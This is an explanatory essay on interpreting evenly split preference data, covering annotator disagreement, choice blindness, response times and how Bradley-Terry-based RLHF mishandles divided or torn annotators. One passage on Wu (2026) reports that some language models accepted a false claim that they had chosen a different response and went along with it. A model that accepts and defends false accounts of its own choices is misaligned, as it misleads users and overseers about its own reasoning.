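Suppose two coders agree on 80% of the answers, and each codes 50% as one-sided, 30% as two-sided and 20% as "nothing important differs". By chance they would agree on 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of answers, so κ is 0.42/0.62, or about 0.68. If κ is low, the coders can discuss their differences and rewrite the instructions, but they should then measure agreement again on answers they have not discussed.

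### Why annotators disagree about AI responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets used to train language models. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. They selected pairs on which annotators favoured different responses, leaving out those where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. The selected pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

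Zhang and colleagues developed ten categories of disagreement from 100 pairs per dataset. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each, with a κ of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. A pair can belong to several categories, so the percentages add up to more than 100%. The last column suggests how a developer might interpret each category:

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What it points to |
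|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% | Underspecified question |
| Length | 38% | 44% | Different tastes |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Different tastes |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Different tastes |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Different tastes, or an unstated audience |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Different values |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% | Different expectations, or an unclear question |
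| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Different values |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Different values or tastes |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Choice noise, or different views on how much an error matters |

For example, one user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's advantages and the other imitated its command line. The user could have prevented the disagreement by saying which they wanted. Another user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejected the idea and the other offered suggestions. Clearer wording would probably not settle that disagreement, because it concerns what a model ought to do.

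Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from annotators' individual preferences and not from their errors. Their evidence is indirect, because the researchers assigned the causes without asking the annotators. If one response is seven times as long as the other, length is a plausible cause of disagreement, but an annotator may have chosen for some other reason or for none. The annotators also never judged the same pair twice, so one who seems to like short answers might choose the long one if asked again. The researchers also had no category for annotators who were torn between the two responses.

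Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an example from another dataset in which 22 annotators split evenly between two summaries of a post about a road trip. Both summaries ask whether the traveller should revisit places from childhood or see new ones, and one also asks for the best route. The annotators might have found this difference trivial, or they might have disagreed about whether the route belonged in a summary, and we can't tell which from their votes.

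Having people exchange reasons can at least show how firmly they hold their views. Gooding and Mansoor report that the researchers who collected this dataset agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. After they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. This suggests that few of their disagreements were firm, though colleagues may also have given way to each other.

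Disagreement can also depend on how the question is asked. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators judge the same 720 pairs in two formats, once by rating each response and once by choosing between them. Two people judged each pair. The pairs that caused strong disagreement were mostly different in the two formats, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev attribute this mainly to the format, but nobody judged the pairs twice in the same format, so ordinary inconsistency could explain some of the difference. Developers should therefore be cautious about treating a disagreement as a property of the two responses.

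### Let people judge their own reasons later

Written reasons can also help separate errors from real differences. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to do this on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could give more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, giving 1,933 explanations in total.

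At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

In one pair, the first sentence said that a price might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said that it could be as much as $5. Two annotators answered that neither label applied, since the first sentence gives no upper limit. Another saw a contradiction, explaining that the text says cents and not dollars, but rejected this explanation in the second round. Two other annotators still accepted it, so a majority vote on the explanation would have missed the error.

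Annotators accepted 89% of their own explanations. Under the researchers' rule, 129 of the 878 combinations of a sentence pair and a label (about 15%) were errors. The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per pair, so much of the variation remained. However, annotators may have rejected one of their own explanations because a colleague's was more persuasive, rather than because they had made a mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same two rounds to estimate how difficult each item is and how annotators differ in lasting ways.

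The company could show employees a shuffled list of choices and reasons a few weeks after the first form, and ask which reasons make sense. An employee who rejects her own reason may have ticked it carelessly or may have changed her mind since. The choice of a weekend trip has no correct answer to check against, so the company couldn't tell which.

### What interviews add

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a kidney. Each participant judged two pairs of patients from the earlier study of how stable such choices are. Participants split 14 to 6 on one pair and 12 to 8 on the other.

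When participants split over a pair, those who chose the same patient had decided in different ways. In the first pair, one participant quickly chose patient A because A had more dependents, a healthier weight and more years to gain, and dismissed patient B's longer wait as irrelevant. Another also chose A, but only after counting three points for A and two for B and treating dependents and years of life as more important.

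The second pair set a patient with a dependent and 10 years to gain against one with no dependents and 20 years to gain. One participant chose the patient with the dependent but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," which sounds like conflict. Another said that the positives and negatives cancelled out, and decided by who had waited longer. This could describe either a tie or a failure to compare. A near-tie seems somewhat more likely because waiting time settled the choice, but an interviewer could have checked by making one patient slightly better off.

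The interviews also show why coders need more than a list of topics. Many participants mentioned the waiting list, but some took a long wait as a sign of urgent need, some as a measure of suffering, and others as a matter of fairness. A coder who recorded only "waiting list" would have missed that participants were applying different values.

Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently and discussed their differences. They studied how people decide and did not classify participants as firm, torn or indifferent, so the interviews provide examples of each kind of reasoning but no estimate of how common each is.

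### People defend choices they did not make

All of this assumes that people know why they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) cast doubt on that in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

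Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including swaps that participants later claimed to have noticed raised the figure to at most 26%. Johansson and colleagues named this failure to notice "choice blindness". Three raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, found those explanations as emotional, specific and confident as the others. Some explanations mentioned features that only the rejected face had, while others fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn.

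The effect is weaker but still large for moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements before asking for reasons. Participants noticed at once in 34% of cases when the statements were general principles and in 49% when they concerned current issues. People with stronger opinions noticed more often, but almost a third of the reversals went undetected even for ratings at the very ends of the scale.

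In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with AI responses. Fifty online participants each judged 20 pairs, and on four of these the next page showed the rejected response as their choice. They objected in only 18 of 200 cases, or 9%. The reasons they gave break down as follows:

| Reasons after a swap | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Fitted the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
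| Fitted the response they were shown | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

The study was small. Language models did the initial coding, which Wu says was then checked by hand. Participants saw only one response when they were asked for reasons, so they had to remember unfamiliar text. Annotators who can see both responses throughout might notice more swaps. About 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness, so some may have noticed the swap and said nothing.

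Developers can't avoid the problem simply by asking language models for reasons instead. Wu falsely told 15 models, without pressuring them, that they had chosen the other response. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the claim in 4% to 33% of cases. One model accepted it 1.5% of the time when its earlier reasoning was still in the context and 52% when only its choice was.

### What reasons can still show

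Choice blindness mainly weakens one-sided reasons as evidence, because someone who chose by tossing a coin can defend the result as fluently as a firm supporter can. Suppose 90% of firm employees and 60% of torn ones give one-sided reasons after ticking a box, while the rest give weighty reasons for both trips. A one-sided answer is then only 1.5 times as likely from a firm employee as from a torn one. A two-sided answer is four times as likely from a torn employee as from a firm one, so it is much better evidence.

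Indifferent people may also invent differences. Wu recounts an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned the position, and the reasons they gave were based on differences they thought they saw. The company can measure this tendency by listing one trip twice and asking for reasons to choose each listing.

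The company can also ask a random half of the staff for their reasons before they choose, so that they aren't defending an answer they have already given. Writing down reasons may change what an employee prefers, as it seems to have done for some participants in the kidney study, so the company should compare the choice frequencies in the two halves.

Even a reason that did not cause the choice can show how someone understood the question. If half the staff mention their children and the other half write about a quiet weekend for adults, the company has found an ambiguity it can fix. Asking how confident people are may also help. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found that people in Argentina were less confident about answers the researchers had altered, even when they did not notice the change.

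### What response times add

People tend to answer slowly when their preference is weak or they feel conflicted. Keswani and colleagues had the impression that participants decided quickly when everything they cared about favoured one patient. An even split of fast answers therefore fits a staff with firm, opposing preferences better than one whose members struggle to choose.

Response times also depend on reading speed, the length of the options and interruptions. The company should start the clock when both trips are visible and compare each employee's time with her own times on easy questions, such as a seaside trip with or without breakfast. It should time the choice before it asks for reasons, because an employee who has written down her reasons has already done much of the thinking.

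The economists Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, showed how response times can reveal the direction of a preference without assuming a particular form of noise. Let V be how far the seaside is ahead of the mountains in a person's mind when she answers. V varies from one occasion to the next. She chooses the seaside if V is positive and the mountains if it is negative, and the further V is from zero, the faster she answers. Her preference is the sign of the average of V. She prefers the seaside if, for every time limit t,

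P(chooses the seaside within t) ≥ P(chooses the mountains within t)

and the inequality is strict for some range of time limits.

To see why, note that she answers within a given time only if V is at least some distance c from zero. A shorter limit means a larger c. The condition therefore says that V is at least as likely to be above c as below −c, whatever c is. The average of V is

∫ [P(V > c) − P(V < −c)] dc, taken over all c from 0 upwards

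so it must be positive.

Suppose an employee answers the question 20 times and chooses each trip 10 times:

| Time limit | Seaside choices so far | Mountain choices so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 4 | 1 |
| 4 seconds | 7 | 3 |
| 8 seconds | 9 | 8 |
| None | 10 | 10 |

The seaside is level or ahead at every time limit, so if these counts reflected her true probabilities, she would prefer it on average despite the even split. Twenty answers are too few to be confident of that. If the mountains had been ahead at some time limits and the seaside at others, the condition would not show which she prefers on average.

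The company could pool the whole staff's response times, but the result would describe the average strength of feeling. If the staff were evenly split and the seaside's supporters cared more and answered faster, the pooled data would favour the seaside even though half the staff preferred the mountains. The result would also be valid only if everyone with the same V took the same time to answer.

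Slow responses alone can't distinguish near-indifference from incomparability. The employee who draws a new weight w for rest each time has V = (1 + 4w) − (5 − 4w) = 8w − 4, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −4 and +4. A colleague might value the trips equally but have fluctuating impressions of them, so that her V is also spread evenly between −4 and +4. Under the model, both women would choose each trip equally often and take the same time to decide.

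Outside the model, either state can also produce fast answers. An indifferent employee may tick a box at once because nothing is at stake, and one who can't compare the trips may give up weighing them and tick whichever came first.

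## Combine the tests and act on the result

Response times can't always separate indifference from incomparability, and no other test separates all the explanations either, so the company can learn more by combining tests. The table shows what to expect when forced choices split evenly and one explanation holds for the whole staff. Incomparability has two rows because employees who can't compare the trips may make a new choice each time or keep repeating their first one.

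| Behind the even split | Repeats | Small improvement | Extra boxes | Random default | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | About half change | Anything from no effect to a large one | Few use them | About half keep it | One-sided, but may favour the other trip next time |
| Indifference | About half change | Nearly everyone takes it | "Equally good" | Most keep it | Nothing important differs |
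| Incomparability, fresh pick | About half change | Little effect | "I can't say" | Most keep it | Weighty on both sides |
| Incomparability, fixed pick | Few change | Little effect | "I can't say" | Most keep it | Weighty on both sides |
| Firm split | Few change | Little effect, unless preferences are weak | Few use them | About half keep it | One-sided, opposite in the two camps |

How much a small improvement changes noisy choices depends on the source of the noise. Employees who tick boxes carelessly will hardly react to a free breakfast, but those whose impressions of the two trips fluctuate will react strongly if the breakfast is worth a lot compared with the fluctuations.

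Any two tests together leave fewer explanations open:

| Tests combined | Explanations they leave together |
|---|---|
| Repeats and extra boxes | None |
| Repeats and reasons | None |
| Repeats and random default | Indifference and incomparability with a fresh pick |
| Repeats and small improvement | A firm split and incomparability with a fixed pick; noise may also resemble indifference or incomparability with a fresh pick |
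| Any two tests without repeats | The two kinds of incomparability; also noise and a firm split, unless an improvement moves many choices |

The first two pairs of tests tell all the cases apart only if employees use the boxes as intended or give their true reasons. People readily defend choices they never made, so it is better to combine repeats with the boxes. The company can then check the "equally good" answers by making a small improvement to one option, and use a random default to check whether employees are repeating arbitrary picks.

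### From counts to a verdict

A real staff will usually be a mixture, so the company also needs to estimate how common each state is. Suppose a larger company assigns 3,800 employees at random to four groups:

| Form | Employees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One forced choice | 2,000 | 1,000 seaside, 1,000 mountains |
| The same forced choice twice | 400 | 80 change their answer |
| Two extra boxes | 400 | 140 seaside, 140 mountains, 40 "equally good", 80 "I can't say" |
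| Forced choice, free breakfast at the seaside | 1,000 | 550 seaside, 450 mountains |

Employees disagreed with themselves 20% of the time. With an even split, τ is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, and its standard error is

2 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.04

The true τ probably lies between 0.52 and 0.68, if the two answers are independent. The estimate of α from the extra boxes is 0.3, give or take 0.045. The breakfast moved choices by 5 percentage points, give or take about 4.

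The simplest account takes the boxes at face value. On this account, 70% of the staff have a strict preference, 10% are indifferent and 20% can't compare the trips. If everyone without a preference tosses a fresh coin when forced to choose, their average answer is 0, and τ comes entirely from the other 70%. Let p be the probability that these employees tick the trip they prefer. Then

0.7 × (2p − 1)² = 0.6

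which makes p about 96%. Of the 400 people who answered twice, we would expect 20 changes among the 280 with a strict preference and 60 among the other 120. That adds up to the 80 changes the company counted. The breakfast result fits as well, since half of the indifferent employees would have ticked the seaside anyway and the breakfast wins over the other half, who make up 5% of the staff.

But other mixtures would produce the same results:

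| The staff | True τ | How often employees follow a strict preference |
|---|---|---|
| As above, but those who can't compare the trips repeat their first pick | 0.4 | 88% |
| As above, but everyone without a preference repeats their first pick | 0.3 | 83% |
| 60% never waver, 10% have a preference that changes at random from day to day, and 30% toss a coin | 0.6 | 100% for the first group |
| 80% have a strict preference, but an eighth of them think it too slight to report when they can opt out | 0.6 | 93% |

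The study does provide evidence against some possibilities, such as every employee lacking a preference on 30% of days. In that case, nobody's average answer could exceed 0.7 in size, and τ could be at most 0.49. The estimate of 0.6 is about two standard errors above that limit, even allowing for the uncertainty in α.

The company could test whether undecided employees repeat their picks by making the 80 who ticked "I can't say" choose twice, some weeks apart. About 40 would change their answer if they picked afresh each time, and hardly any would if they repeated their first pick.

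The company can book without waiting for this. In every mixture in the table, most employees have a preference and about as many favour the sea as the mountains, so two bookings will serve them better than one. The company should first check from their reasons that both groups understood the question the same way. It can then offer indifferent employees whichever trip has places left and give those who can't compare the trips more time. Before paying, it should ask everyone to confirm their choice, because up to one in six of those with a preference may have ticked the wrong trip.

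### Average, personalise or ask

Saravanan and colleagues turn τ and α into a rule with three possible actions:

- If α is above a threshold, ask further questions or abstain.
- If α is not above its threshold but τ is above its own, personalise.
- If neither is above its threshold, average out the noise.

They set both thresholds at 0.15 in their simulations, but their theorems work with any other value. The company's α is 0.3, so it should ask further questions if the threshold for α is 0.15 and personalise if it is 0.35.

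A company can base the threshold on its costs. Suppose a follow-up question takes €2 of each employee's time, and a wrong trip, meaning one the employee would have rejected on reflection, wastes €20. Suppose also that half of the employees who can't compare the trips would get the wrong one without the question, and that asking it prevents this. Asking everyone then saves money if more than 20% of the staff can't compare the trips. If a wrong trip wastes €50, the threshold falls to 8%.

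The rule also assigns one action to each question, although the company can book for employees who have a preference and ask only the others. It treats ties and incomparability alike too. If α came entirely from ties, further questions would waste everyone's time, so the company should apply the threshold only to the share of employees who can't compare the trips.

Saravanan and colleagues also prove how many answers are enough to choose the right action. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any true value of τ or α and its threshold, Q the number of questions, and δ the acceptable probability of choosing a wrong action for any of them. For each question, the analyst needs at least

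- (32/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ) repeated pairs of answers,
- (128/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ) anonymous forced choices, and
- (2/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ) answers with an opt-out.

In the worked study, α exceeds the 0.15 threshold by 0.15 and τ exceeds it by 0.45, so Γ is 0.15. For one question and a 5% risk of error, the guarantee requires 6,809 repeated pairs, 27,236 anonymous answers and 426 answers with an opt-out.

These numbers are very conservative. Based on standard errors, about 170 repeated pairs would put τ within 0.15 of its true value 95% of the time when the split is even, and 43 opt-out answers would do the same for α. The guarantee requires more because it covers every possible population and holds each estimate to within half of Γ. Saravanan and colleagues used at most 64 repeated pairs and 64 opt-out answers per question in their simulations. Their formulas would have required more than 9,000 repeated pairs,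 even for a single question.

The formulas still show what increases the number of answers needed per question. Going from one question to 100 only about doubles it, but reducing Γ from 0.15 to 0.05 multiplies it by nine. If a pilot study puts α close to the threshold, the company may do better to stop collecting answers and decide which mistake would do less harm.

### What an even split teaches an AI system

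Developers of language models usually go straight from comparisons to scores. They fit the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score r and assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If A wins half of its comparisons with B, the score difference that fits this pair is zero, whether the annotators were indifferent, torn, careless or firmly divided. Training on these scores does not push the language model towards either response. This is harmless if the annotators were indifferent. If they were divided, the model may give half its users an answer they dislike, and if they were torn, it has not learned to ask the user a question first.

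With more than two responses, the model also restricts how the choice frequencies of different pairs relate. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 for each pair. Bradley-Terry multiplies them, so A must beat C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Real data may not fit this pattern. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fitted model then gives the closest choice frequencies it can represent, with more weight on pairs that annotators compared more often. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, its predicted frequencies were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the data broke the model's assumptions and 2.8 points when they did not.

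A good fit is not evidence that people agree. If two equal camps have exactly opposite preferences, the Bradley-Terry model fits their combined choices perfectly by giving every response the same score.

### When the popular response has the lower average

Many developers would be content with a model that satisfies people on average. But comparisons can point the wrong way here too. Suppose each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with her own utilities. For 60% of people, the utility of A minus that of B is +2 on the model's scale, and for the other 40% it is −4. The share of choices for A is

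0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−4) ≈ 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 ≈ 54%

The average difference is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so B is better on average, yet the fitted model gives A the higher score. The minority feels twice as strongly, but σ flattens out for large differences, so the extra strength hardly changes how often they choose B.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the assistant to mention the grant less often. This makes its answers slightly better for most users but much worse for the students who need the money.

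When annotators compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility if differences between people add random variation to each response's utility, drawn independently from the same distribution. In general, though, no method can recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

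Borda count can also reward responses that few people like much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with three equally common types of reader, who assign these utilities to summaries:

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

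The medium summary has the lowest average, but it beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons and so has the highest Borda count. The short and long summaries split evenly against each other. Two-thirds of readers care a great deal about length, but a developer who saw three such close results might assume that readers don't care about it.

The Borda ranking also depends on which responses the developer puts up for comparison. The same paper estimated each political group's utilities from its answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 306 questions, the Borda ranking changed when some options came up for comparison more often than others, and for 136 of these a different option came first. The average-utility ranking doesn't depend on how often each option comes up.

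Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss of average utility can be. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and let β measure how sharply choices respond to them. The earlier reversal fits this scale with β = 4: the majority gives A 0.5 and B 0, while the minority gives A 0 and B 1. The averages are 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so a developer who picks A gives up a quarter of the achievable utility. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee that the best average is less than

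(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

times the average it achieves. For β = 4 this is about 2.1, so any method will achieve less than half of the best average in some populations.

The choice of method still matters. When training has to keep the language model close to its original behaviour, as developers usually require, the worst-case ratio for standard RLHF can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst-case ratio stays near β/2 for an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which selects a model that no permitted rival would beat in more than half of comparisons. Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases.

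### Estimating the spread without knowing its cause

Siththaranjan and colleagues try to represent disagreement without identifying its source. Their model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on comparisons in which annotators had been told to choose either the more helpful response or the less harmful one. A standard scoring model trained on both sets of comparisons rated a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. Using the low end of each answer's range from their model reduced this share to 13%. Accuracy in predicting which ordinary answers people found more helpful fell only from 68% to 66%.

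Caution about disputed answers therefore seems useful, but a wide range of scores doesn't show why people disagreed. Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately include noisy decisions among the hidden influences their method can detect. In one version, each response has a bell curve of scores, and the model predicts an even split between two responses with the same average, however wide their curves are. It can learn the widths only from comparisons with other responses, and it relies on an assumed shape for the curves.

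### Putting the average right with repeats

Data that link answers from the same person can help. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* corrects direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting separate scores first. Let D be a person's utility difference between two responses and D̄ its average over people. Then

share choosing the first response ≈ σ(D̄) + ½ σ″(D̄) × Var(D)

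Standard training keeps only the first term. The second accounts for differences between people, and we can estimate it from repeats. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model, the variance of their probabilities of choosing the first response is τ/4, and dividing it by σ′(D̄)² gives approximately Var(D). But σ″ is zero at D̄ = 0, so a difference of zero still fits an exactly even split, whatever τ is.

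Another method in the same paper uses panels with one annotator of each type and keeps only unanimous verdicts. In a panel that matches the reversal, three people have a difference of +2 and two have −4. The odds that a unanimous verdict favours A are e^(3×2 − 2×4) = e⁻², so B wins about 88% of unanimous verdicts. The method correctly identifies B as better on average, but fewer than two panels in 1,000 would be unanimous. The paper also proves that with more than three types, any training objective of this direct kind that reliably finds the best average must discard every comparison that splits the panel.

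In an experiment with three simulated types of user who liked different lengths, the unanimous labels raised agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% for a scoring model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for a language model trained directly. The researchers obtained these labels by redrawing the simulated answers until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, asked how often each person has to judge the same pair before the average-utility ranking becomes recoverable. If a person chooses A with probability p, her utility difference on the model's scale is

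ln(p / (1 − p)) = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³]/3 + …

Since t answers per person reveal only the first t moments of p, they leave the later terms undetermined. One of their estimators uses as many terms as there are answers. For someone who chose A w times in t answers, it estimates the difference as H(w) − H(t − w), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0. The table shows its expected average in the reversal, where the true value is −0.4:

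| Answers per person | 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 12 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected average difference | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.005 | −0.40 |

With this estimator, the developer would rank the wrong response first unless each person judged the pair at least 12 times. With exactly 12 judgments each, the average is so close to zero that the developer would need a huge number of people to establish its sign.

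The number of repeats depends on Δ, the smallest gap in average utility that the developer wants to detect. If the developer fits each person's difference within the possible range and averages the results, the number can grow in proportion to 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples it. Aiyer and Shao give three estimators that reduce the growth to log(1/Δ), so halving the gap adds a roughly constant number of repeats. They prove that no method can beat this rate in the worst case. One of the three stops after a random number of answers and gives more weight to the rare long sequences. In one set of simulations, it needed 1 to 2.24 answers per person on average, though a few people had to answer many more times.

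Existing data rarely contain even that many. A 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare language models, has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The users also chose their own prompts.

These methods also assume that a person's answers are independent and that she has a definite utility difference to estimate. An annotator who can't compare two responses and picks afresh each time has an expected difference of zero, like one who is indifferent. If she instead repeats her first pick 12 times, the estimator gives her a difference of H(12), or about 3.1. She would appear to have a stronger preference than the majority in the reversal, whose true difference is 2.
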